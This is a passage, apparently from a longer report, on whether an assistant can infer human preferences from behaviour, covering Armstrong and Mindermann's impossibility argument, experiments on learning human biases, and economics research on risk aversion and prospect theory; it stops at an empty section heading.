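Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy without explaining it. They also show how to reverse both signs in a sensible pair. Suppose a sensible account of the demonstrator is a utility function that assigns 0 to nothing, 0.91 to a payoff of 8 and 1 to a payoff of 10. Then all of these pairs predict that the person picks S:

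| Planner | Reward function | What a helper pursuing that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks S, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Has no reason to prefer S or R |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for picking S, 0 for picking R | Picks S |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for picking S, 0 for picking R | Picks R |
| Picks the highest average utility | 0 for nothing, 0.91 for 8, 1 for 10 | Picks S |
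| Picks the lowest average utility | 0 for nothing, −0.91 for 8, −1 for 10 | Picks R, or fails on purpose if it can |

The last row describes someone who wants to end up with nothing but always chooses the worst action for achieving that. The same reversal works for any pair of a planner p and a reward function r. If −p is the planner that does with r what p would do with −r, then −p applied to −r produces the same policy as p applied to r.

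The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a helper follows, its regret (the shortfall from the best policy) under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function. For a single choice, suppose the reward for each option can be anything from −1 to 1. A helper that always picks S has a regret of 2 if S is worth −1 and R is worth 1. A helper that flips a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no other rule has a better worst case. So without assumptions about the planner, a helper that has watched the person for years cannot guarantee a lower average regret than one that flips a coin.

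### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, does not rule out planners that reliably choose the worst available action, even though nobody believes people behave this way. They measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to that minimum, because a programmer who has the policy can build each of them in a few extra lines. For example, one line can set the reward to 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise. Reversing the signs of the sensible pair adds little more than two minus signs to its program.

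They also argue, without proof, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify which parts of the behavior are biases and how strong each bias is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to quantify many effects like this.

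That step could be wrong, because the shortest program for human behavior might work by representing what people want and then applying their biases. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the policy, and Occam's razor would produce a tie instead of favoring the wrong answer. But the pair with reversed signs would also be in the tie, so a helper still couldn't tell which pair to act on.

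The measure also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express their constructions briefly. They also consider other measures, such as penalizing slow programs or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, and expect the same problem with these.

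In practice, engineers exclude the absurd planners by assuming that people are roughly rational, as in the Boltzmann model. But this assumption doesn't separate the more ordinary explanations for picking S. A person with a concave utility function and correct beliefs is roughly rational, and so is a risk-neutral person who mistakenly thinks that R fails a quarter of the time. A helper should pick S for the first person and R for the second.

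### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring goals from behavior requires what they call normative assumptions, which concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as a mistake. No one can derive these assumptions from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that a conclusion about what ought to be the case requires a premise beyond the facts about what is the case.

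One objection is that people infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. If so, engineers would need to find out what those assumptions are and build them in.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker hand. Alice has a full house and will lose only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but neither explanation is absurd because each pairs a different goal with different beliefs.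 Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that inspecting Alice's decision procedure could help, because she would estimate her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second. To do this with a human brain, though, an observer would first have to know which signals represent the cards and which represent Bob.

Shared assumptions may be least reliable for gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky presented the Allais paradox, a pair of choices where a preference for certainty conflicts with expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ellsberg's respondents divided similarly over the urns. An engineer who asks people whether picking S is a mistake should expect some disagreement.

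Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which even perfect prediction of behavior would not be enough to identify a person's values. Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior well in a wide range of hypothetical situations, but most people would still say that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base that judgment on what they know about addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption. One candidate is that people choose more in line with their values when they have had time to think, consult experts or try out the options. A learner could then give more weight to considered choices, but that assumption is itself normative.

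### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough, because a planner that always picks the worst option can be just as consistent. So they also assumed either that the engineer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

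In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah said he couldn't formally define planning "in the same way", because a single planner can contain separate instructions for every task. In practice, the researchers trained one neural network for all the tasks and relied on such networks' tendency to learn simple patterns.

They tested this on simulated people who moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and a move sometimes slipped sideways. Some of these people were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations. Another type, which they call underconfident, overestimated the chance of slipping and took long detours around the penalties. The researchers measured success by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and calculating what share of the best possible total reward that plan would earn.

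On average, learning the planner from tasks with known rewards earned about 90%, and starting from an optimal planner and adjusting it earned 85–86%. The same kind of network earned 80% when it assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational and 67% when it assumed the person was optimal. Learning the planner without known rewards or an optimal starting point earned close to zero, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

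These gains were smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. When the simulated person had no bias, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, systems will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

The results for the underconfident type are the most relevant to caution, and they show no clear benefit from learning the bias. When this person's choices contained no random noise, learning the bias from known rewards earned 87%, assuming an optimal person earned 88%, and an exact algorithm that assumed no bias earned 99%. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work this well because the learner can see where the best square is as long as the person eventually reaches it. An overcautious walker takes a longer route to the same place, but someone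 who picks S ends up with a different payoff, so a learner can't infer the goal from the outcome in the same way.

Assuming known rewards also requires deciding whether caution is an error, as fitting β on tasks with known payoffs did. If the engineer records the reward in the training tasks as the payoff in money, the network will learn to correct for caution in other tasks. Shah and colleagues list risk aversion among people's systematic biases, and that may be right for some people, but the network's treatment of caution as a bias comes from the engineer's choice of reward, not from the data. The same is true of *Supervised Reward Inference*, which also relies on tasks with known rewards.

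### Estimating false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a person who fit the Boltzmann model perfectly would have to know the exact value of every action. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) relax this requirement. They assume that a person acts almost optimally given fixed beliefs about how the world works. They use tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable, and can then use those beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

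A single task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions will do, because any action would look sensible if the person believed that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or allow only beliefs in which each action leads to an outcome that some available action could really produce.

The researchers tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. As in the recordings that Hong and colleagues used, the players seemed to misjudge gravity and often crashed, and the beliefs fitted to their play described a slower game than the real one. The researchers then added software that replaced each command with the one most likely to have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out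 their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Applied to S and R, the same approach would always attribute a false belief to the person. With β = 1 and a risk-neutral person, the 95 choices of S imply a belief that R succeeds only 51% of the time. This fits the choices exactly, as a failure payoff of −39.4 did, and a helper that accepted it would treat S as a mistake and pick R instead. In Lunar Lander, the players' crashes and their greater enjoyment of the assisted game were further evidence that they were making mistakes, but there is no such evidence when someone picks S and collects 8 every time.

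Reddy and colleagues also simulated a learner that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, without any known rewards. It did better than chance but much worse than their own method, and they connect this shortfall to Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

### Conditions from econometrics

Economists call this the identification problem, the question of when choices determine the rewards and beliefs behind them. Rawat and Rust show that choices provide far too few numbers to determine both. In a task with 100 states and 3 actions, a policy consists of 200 independent probabilities, while the person's beliefs about where each action leads involve about 30,000, and the rewards are also unknown.

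A common solution is to assume that rewards and beliefs each follow a known formula with a few unknown parameters, which can let researchers estimate both together. The accuracy of the estimates then depends on the accuracy of the formulas. For example, if the formula for rewards has no parameter for risk attitudes, researchers may attribute a person's caution to their beliefs.

Another assumption, called rational expectations, is that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. An engineer who makes this assumption, and who knows the discount factor and the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, can recover all the other rewards. But the assumption excludes false beliefs, so a person who overestimates how often R fails will appear to have unusual preferences.

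Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can fit the behavior perfectly and still give wrong predictions in new circumstances. In an extreme case, the analyst sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. For the demonstrator who picks S 95% of the time, that gives −0.05 for S and −3.0 for R. Rewards set this way always fit, but like Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, they only restate the behavior.

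Observing the same person in a second environment can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards can be identified up to a constant from behavior in two environments with sufficiently different probabilities. The proof still requires a correct model of how the person chooses and what the person believes in each environment.

An analyst who knows the rewards can instead estimate the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that inferred what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. The study set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, which few would dispute. Tennis also avoids the problem of concave utility, because the curvature of a utility function doesn't matter when there are only two possible outcomes. Anyone who prefers winning should maximize the chance of it.

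Filan describes building this property into an experiment by paying people in lottery tickets. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so under expected utility theory two tickets are twice as good as one. If S paid 8 tickets, and R paid 10 tickets nine times in ten, a person with correct beliefs should pick R however concave their utility for money is, so a choice of S would need another explanation.

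## How people behave when outcomes are uncertain

Psychologists and economists have asked many thousands of people to make choices like S versus R. A learner can use their results to judge, before seeing any of a demonstrator's behavior, how much caution to expect and which explanations of that caution are plausible.

### Ten lottery choices

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a list of ten choices between a safe lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries have a 10% chance of paying their higher prize in the first choice, and that chance rises by ten percentage points with each choice, to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person picks the safe lottery four times and switches at the fifth choice, where the risky lottery averages about $1.98 and the safe one $1.80. Holt and Laury paid each person for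 one of the ten choices, picked at random.

The number of safe choices a person makes measures their caution and gives a range for r, which sets the curvature of the utility function x^(1−r). At r = 0 the person is risk-neutral, and at r = 0.5 their utility is the square root of x. Six safe choices imply that r is between 0.41 and 0.68.

With these small prizes, 66% of people made more than four safe choices, 26% made exactly four and 8% made fewer. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90, sometimes paying in cash and sometimes asking people only to imagine the money.

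| Size of prizes | Average safe choices, real money | Average safe choices, imagined money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | not tested |
| 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |

At the highest stakes, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people in those sessions picked the safe lottery in all the first nine choices. In the ninth, they gave up about $136 in expected winnings to avoid a one-in-ten chance of getting only $9.

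Random slips by risk-neutral people can't explain these results. In the Boltzmann model with average payoffs, a person who chooses completely at random makes five safe choices on average, and a more precise person makes fewer. Larger prizes also widen the gaps in value between the lotteries, which should have moved people toward the four safe choices that risk neutrality predicts, but people moved further from four.

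Some people made errors. On their first pass through the list, 28 of 212 went back to the safe lottery after switching to the risky one. The tenth choice is a check for errors because it is between two certain prizes, and no attitude to risk can justify taking the smaller one. Two people took the smaller prize, both when the prizes were hypothetical.

In these sessions, the large cash prizes always came after the small ones, and Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that this order exaggerated the effect of the stakes. Holt and Laury (2005) then gave each of 168 students only one version of the list. Multiplying the prizes by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with imagined money. A learner that relies on people's answers about large imagined stakes will therefore tend to underestimate their caution.

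### Prospect theory

Expected utility theory can explain a steady preference for the safe lottery, but it fails on some closely related choices. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) asked 95 people to choose between an 80% chance of 4,000 Israeli pounds and a certain 3,000, about a month's income for a typical family. Eighty percent chose the certain sum. When Kahneman and Tversky divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No utility function can produce this reversal. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, dividing both chances by four also divides both average utilities by four, so their order stays the same.

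In their alternative, prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to get. As in the later version that Tung and colleagues used, people are also loss averse and replace each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students. With their median estimates, the value of a gain or loss x is

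v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses,

and the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and a 95% chance as about 79%. Loss aversion was just as visible in the raw answers. The students would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win about $202.

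Under these estimates, a person's choice between S and R depends on the reference point. Someone who expects nothing treats both options as gains and picks S, which scores 6.2 against 5.4 for R. S also scores higher under Tung and colleagues' slightly different weighting formula. Someone who counts on getting 8 treats S as no change and R as a likely gain of 2 with a small chance of losing 8. This person also picks S, which scores 0 against −1.1 for R. But someone who counts on getting 10 treats S as a certain loss of 2 and R as a 10% chance of losing 10. This person picks R, which scores −2.9 against −4.1 for S.

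The payoffs are the same in all three cases, so they can't explain why a person whose expectations change from day to day switches between S and R. A learner that records only payoffs will probably treat the switching as noise.

### The fourfold pattern

Prospect theory predicts caution in some situations and risk-seeking in others. Tversky and Kahneman offered their students gambles on $100 and worked out the certain sum each gamble was worth to the students. The table shows the median answers and a choice that follows from each.

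| Gamble | Average | Worth to the median student | Example of a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Takes a certain $85 instead |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Turns down a certain $10 to gamble |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Gambles to avoid a certain loss of $90 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Pays $7 to avoid the gamble |

The students were cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk-seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern.

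Twenty-five students are a small sample, but the main findings of prospect theory have held up in much larger ones. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They grouped the original 20 choices into 13 contrasts that test the theory's predictions. Twelve replicated, though some effects were weaker than in 1979. As in the original study, participants only imagined the money, so the replication is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their strength when the stakes are real.

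### Why small refusals cannot come from concave utility of wealth

Textbook expected utility theory applies the utility function to a person's total wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that a concave function of this kind cannot sensibly explain caution about small sums. In his best-known example, a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If concave utility of wealth is the only reason, the person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money.

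One way to see this is to let D be the utility the person would lose along with the first $100. Turning down the bet means that gaining $110 adds at most D. The person would also turn down the bet after becoming $110 richer, so a second $110 adds no more than the last $100 of the first $110 did. Because the curve is concave, that last $100 was worth at most 10/11 of the whole $110. The same argument applies to every further step, so the utility of an unlimited gain is at most

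D × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11D.

By contrast, each further $100 lost takes away at least as much utility as the one before. Because the person also refuses the bet at lower levels of wealth, this amount rises steadily, so losing $1,000 takes away more than 14D, which no gain can make up for.

Almost everyone would accept a chance of a billion dollars on those terms, so people who refuse the small bet must have some other reason, possibly loss aversion. A person who wants to win about twice what they might lose will refuse to risk $100 for $110 but will risk $1,000 for $2,100.

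Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to many other theories, so giving up expected utility is not enough to escape the problem. Measuring outcomes from a reference point seems to matter more, and Holt and Laury's results support this. Four people in their highest-paying sessions won $346.50 and then repeated the list of choices with the original small prizes. Three made the same number of safe choices as before, and one made fewer. Holt and Laury also knew of no experiment showing that wealth affects people's attitudes to risk.

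Choosing the wrong curve can cause the same problem over a much smaller range. One popular utility function, −exp(−ax), assumes that a person's aversion to a gamble of a given size never changes. Holt and Laury found that a = 0.2 correctly predicts about five safe choices with the original prizes. With prizes 20 times as large, it predicts nine, but people made six. A more flexible curve, which uses only the payoffs from the experiment, fitted people's choices well from a few dollars to several hundred. On that curve, relative risk aversion, the quantity that r measures, rises from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180. It is risky for a learner to extrapolate any of these curves far beyond the stakes it has observed.

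### Insurance deductibles

Kahneman and Tversky point out that people often prefer insurance with limited coverage and a low deductible (the part of a loss the customer has to pay) to a comparable policy with more coverage and a higher deductible. Concave utility predicts the opposite, because the largest losses should matter most.

Suppose a customer pays an extra $40 a year to cut the deductible by $500 and has a 5% chance of making a claim. The lower deductible saves $25 a year on average, so a learner that assumes risk neutrality will record the purchase as a $15 mistake. To explain the purchase by concave utility alone, with the curve −exp(−ax), the learner would have to assume so much curvature that the customer would refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $370 or win any amount, however large. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a 5% chance of losing $500 is about as bad as a certain loss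 of $41, so the customer buys the lower deductible. A false belief could also explain the purchase, because a risk-neutral customer will pay the $40 if they put the chance of a claim above 8%.

People are much less willing to pay for partial protection than for full protection. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy they considered barely worth its price, then offered them a version that cost half as much up front. After a loss, the customer had an even chance of paying the other half and receiving full compensation. Otherwise, the company would refund the payment and the customer would bear the whole loss. A person with concave utility should prefer this version to the original, but 80% of the students rejected it.

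Kahneman and Tversky compare this policy to installing a burglar alarm or replacing old tires, which also make a loss less likely without ruling it out. Keeping a long following distance does the same, so many drivers may leave a shorter gap than the insurance they buy would suggest.

### How much people differ

Individuals differ widely from these averages. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which measured risk-taking, patience, trust and other preferences in 80,000 people across 76 countries. Preferences varied more within countries than between them. They also varied with age, gender and cognitive ability, though some of these patterns differed by country. A learner that knows a demonstrator's country or age therefore still has most of its uncertainty about that person's preferences.

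A learner could try to reduce that uncertainty by giving the demonstrator a short test, but the result depends heavily on which test it uses. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Some were questionnaires that asked people how willing they were to take risks, and others asked how often they smoked, gambled or did other risky things. The rest were behavioral tasks, mostly with real money, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a balloon that might burst.

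The behavioral tasks agreed poorly with each other, with an average correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each task and averaged the ranks, the result looked almost the same as random rankings would. The tasks that involved choosing between lotteries had something in common, but it had little to do with how people described themselves.

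Self-reports were more stable over time than behavioral tasks. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures six months later, the average correlation between their first and second scores was 0.68 for questionnaires and 0.46 for behavioral tasks. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor of risk preference from all the measures together, similar to the general factor in intelligence research. This factor had a correlation of 0.85 over the six months, but it explained almost none of the variation in the behavioral tasks.

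Fitting a better model to each task does not remove the disagreement. In a companion paper, Pedroni and colleagues found that the same person's prospect theory parameters also differed across the behavioral tasks, partly because people used different strategies. Frey and colleagues suggest that people may form their preferences on the spot, in response to how a task presents the risk. They also suggest that the prizes may have been too small for people to take seriously.

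Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since confirmed the main pattern in a much larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioral tasks. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, below the 0.5 that *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites as the minimum for measures meant to capture the same thing.

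Noise in each measure seems to explain little of the low agreement. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended more on whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment. Even two ways of asking about lotteries can give different results. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently* compares Holt and Laury's list with another method and finds that the two rank the same people quite differently. Raising the stakes fivefold increased caution on Holt and Laury's list but not with the other method.

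### A starting point for a learner

Holt and Laury's results can serve as a rough prior over a demonstrator's risk attitude. With the utility function x^(1−r), a person prefers S to R when r is above about 0.53. With the original prizes, 17% of people made at least seven safe choices, which implies that r is above 0.68. Another 23% made six, so their r could be above or below 0.53. A learner should expect between 17% and 40% of people to prefer S when the stakes are a few dollars. With cash prizes 20 times as large, the range is 39% to 62%.

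Like Laidlaw and Dragan's model, a learner that starts from this spread of attitudes can recognize a consistently cautious person after a few choices. It should be much slower to apply what it learns to a different kind of decision. If the correlation between two tasks is 0.08, the best guess is that someone one standard deviation more cautious than average on the first will be only 0.08 standard deviations more cautious than average on the second. A person's choices between lotteries are therefore very weak evidence of how they will drive. A general questionnaire gives steadier results but may not help much either. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) compares a general scale with separate questions about recreation, health, careers, finance, safety and social situations and, as its title states, finds the general scale inadequate for predicting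 how often people take risks. Where possible, a learner should observe people in the same activity in which it will act for them, and at similar stakes.

The prior must also allow for risk-seeking, which is common. People tend to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss, and to overpay for small chances of large gains. Tversky and Kahneman note that people often prefer betting on a subject they know well to betting on a chance event with the same odds. This is the opposite of the preference for known odds that Ellsberg found with his urns. A learner has to predict these tendencies even though researchers disagree about which of them are mistakes.

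A driver may keep a four-second gap on the way home from work but only a one-second gap on the way to the airport when almost certain to miss a flight, because keeping the usual gap feels like a sure loss. A learner that averages the two trips will get a gap of about two and a half seconds, which the driver didn't choose on either trip.

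## Testing whether a cautious choice is a mistake

People make more safe choices than a risk-neutral person would, but some of those choices may be slips, misreadings or bad arithmetic. An engineer who can question people or change their options can check for these errors. Economists have tried several such checks on choices similar to S versus R, and they disagree about what the results prove.

### Random errors can look like caution

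Someone who flips a coin for every row of Holt and Laury's list makes five safe choices on average. A risk-neutral person makes four, so the coin-flipper appears slightly risk-averse even though their choices don't reflect any attitude to risk. They have a 62% chance of making more than four safe choices and only a 17% chance of making fewer.

Holt and Laury's participants were not flipping coins, since most of them never went back to the safe lottery after leaving it. But a lower rate of errors also distorts the count. Suppose a person intends to make k safe choices in a list of n rows, and in each row has a probability e of picking at random instead. The expected number of safe choices is

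k(1 − e/2) + (n − k)(e/2) = k + e(n/2 − k),

so errors pull the count toward half the rows. They add apparent caution if the person intended fewer safe choices than that, and hide real caution if the person intended more.

This bias undermines one argument that caution is an error. Several studies found that people who do better on intelligence tests are less risk-averse, which might mean that people drop their caution when they think more clearly. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) studied a large sample of the Danish population and made the correlation between test scores and risk aversion positive or negative by changing the list.

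Every lottery in their two lists had two equally likely prizes. In the first list, the safe lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns, and the risky one paid 5 or a larger prize that rose from 60 in the first row to 220 in the tenth. A risk-neutral person makes two safe choices on this list. The second list had slightly different prizes, so a risk-neutral person makes five safe choices.

A mildly risk-averse person, with r = 0.3 in the utility function x^(1−r), who makes no errors will make three safe choices on the first list and seven on the second. If they pick at random in half the rows, they will average four and six instead. The same errors make this person look more cautious on the first list and less cautious on the second.

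Andersson and colleagues found the pattern expected if people with lower test scores make more mistakes. The correlation between a person's score on a reasoning test and their number of safe choices was −0.073 on the first list and +0.114 on the second. The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who answered both lists. These correlations are weak, but a real link between intelligence and caution should not change sign when the prizes change. When they fitted a model that let noise vary with test scores, higher scores were associated with less noise but not with risk aversion.

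Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, combined 62 effect sizes from 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk preference. They attribute the correlations in individual studies to how each task classifies random choices. In one common task, people make 20 choices between an even chance of $300 and a sure amount that rises from $0 to $190. A risk-neutral person gambles about 15 times and someone choosing at random about 10 times, so a risk-neutral person who makes many errors will look risk-averse.

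A learner therefore can't dismiss caution as a habit of people who reason badly. It also can't assume that the caution left after accounting for random slips is deliberate, because some errors are systematic. Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues mention a rule of comparing only the worst outcome of each option. Someone who used it would pick the sure amount throughout the list and look extremely risk-averse. They might endorse the rule on reflection, or use it only to avoid thinking about probabilities.

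### Lotteries with the risk removed

One way to look for systematic errors is to remove the risk from a gamble and change as little else as possible. Option R can be represented as ten boxes, nine containing 10 and one containing nothing. The gamble pays the contents of one box chosen at random, while the riskless version pays the average of all ten, which is always 9. A person who prefers a certain 8 to the riskless version gives up 1, and no attitude to risk can justify this choice because neither option is risky.

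Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, called these riskless versions "mirrors" and asked people to value 12 lotteries and the mirror of each. Each lottery and mirror was described as a set of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing, so the mirror paid exactly $22.50, the average across the boxes. In most tasks, participants chose between the boxes and sure amounts that rose in $1 steps, and the point where they switched gave their valuation.

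People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many. Prospect theory explains this fourfold pattern by decision weights, but the mirrors involved no probabilities. People also put extra weight on negative amounts, even though no loss was possible. Those who made larger errors of this kind with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoff.

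Oprea concludes that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make because lotteries are hard to value, and that policymakers should not accommodate such mistakes. A learner built on this conclusion would give little weight to a preference for S.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of each mirror was about right, while the median valuations of the lotteries still followed prospect theory. The experiment also seems to have been unusually confusing. About 21% of participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25.

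Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the difference comes from using the median. Among people with no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of every mirror was still wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about 75% of individual errors were in that direction.

Both sides can be right about these numbers, because the median describes the typical person and the mean reflects the direction of the errors. Suppose six of ten people correctly value the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 at $2.50, and the other four name amounts that average $12.50. The median is then $2.50, and the mean is $6.50.

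But the direction of the errors does not reveal their cause. If the possible answers run from $0 to $25, a random answer will be above $2.50 nine times in ten, and below $22.50 just as often. Simonsohn points out that careless people will therefore seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, even if they follow no rule for handling probabilities. He suggests that carelessness also explains why the same people went wrong on lotteries and mirrors. In the reply, Oprea shows that the correlation between lottery and mirror errors is about as strong among people with no comprehension errors, and treats it as the main evidence that similar mistakes affect both.

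Choices between two options avoid the problem with the scale, because random answers only push the results toward an even split. Wu ran an experiment with such choices and found that people gambled more often on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.

Oprea showed that people can produce the patterns of prospect theory without any risk, and even his critics' explanation implies that some of the apparent caution in his lottery data is error. But the critics showed that most people who understood the tasks valued the riskless mirrors correctly and still valued the real lotteries above or below their average payoff. His data are therefore poor grounds for dismissing caution in other studies, where far fewer people gave incoherent answers.

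Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show the same patterns but rejects the inference that the patterns therefore don't reflect preferences about risk. A preference about risk can share features with riskless choices, just as people share most of their genes with other apes and are still human. Part of the dispute is over the word "preference", which Oprea uses only for what should count toward a person's welfare, while economists usually use it for whatever a person's choices reveal. Wakker adds that Kahneman and Tversky never presented prospect theory as rational or as limited to risk.

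Wakker also thinks the patterns are irrational, and points to earlier work with Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto on removing them from people's choices to find their underlying preferences. This correction reverses the ranking of S and R. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, S scores 6.2 and R scores 5.4. If the 90% chance is weighted at 90% instead of at its decision weight, R scores 6.8, and a helper should pick R. But the correction assumes that people would want to weigh chances by their true probabilities if they thought about it. Some might not, just as some of Ellsberg's respondents stood by their choices.

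### What makes a choice improvable

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) defines a choice as improvable if a planner who had the same information as the person, fully knew the person's objectives and could optimize perfectly would choose differently. This definition does not depend on expected utility.

A shortcut can be sensible for the person who takes it and still be improvable. A driver who always keeps a four-second gap, instead of working out the best gap for each road, may save enough effort to make up for sometimes keeping a worse gap. The choice is improvable if a system that can do the calculation with almost no effort would pick a gap the driver likes better. This section counts improvable choices as errors because that is the relevant standard for a helper.

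A decision can go wrong because the person misunderstands the options, fails to find the best one, or pursues the wrong objective. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence can prove someone is pursuing the wrong objective. Their example is the claim that people who drink too much soda give too little weight to health. An analyst can show that these people have never considered their health or have false beliefs about the risks, but both are misunderstandings. If someone knows all the consequences and still prefers the soda, the analyst has no further fact to show that the preference is wrong. The same is true of a driver who knows how often cars brake hard, how bad a crash would be and how many minutes the long gap adds, and still wants the gap.

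In practice, analysts start with all of a person's choices, remove those that fail some check, and treat the rest as evidence of what the person values. A choice that passes one check may still be a mistake, but another check may catch it. Bernheim and colleagues therefore worry more about false alarms, where a check rejects a sound choice, than about missed mistakes. For a learner, a false alarm means discarding a safety margin that someone chose on purpose.

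### Three checks with conflicting results

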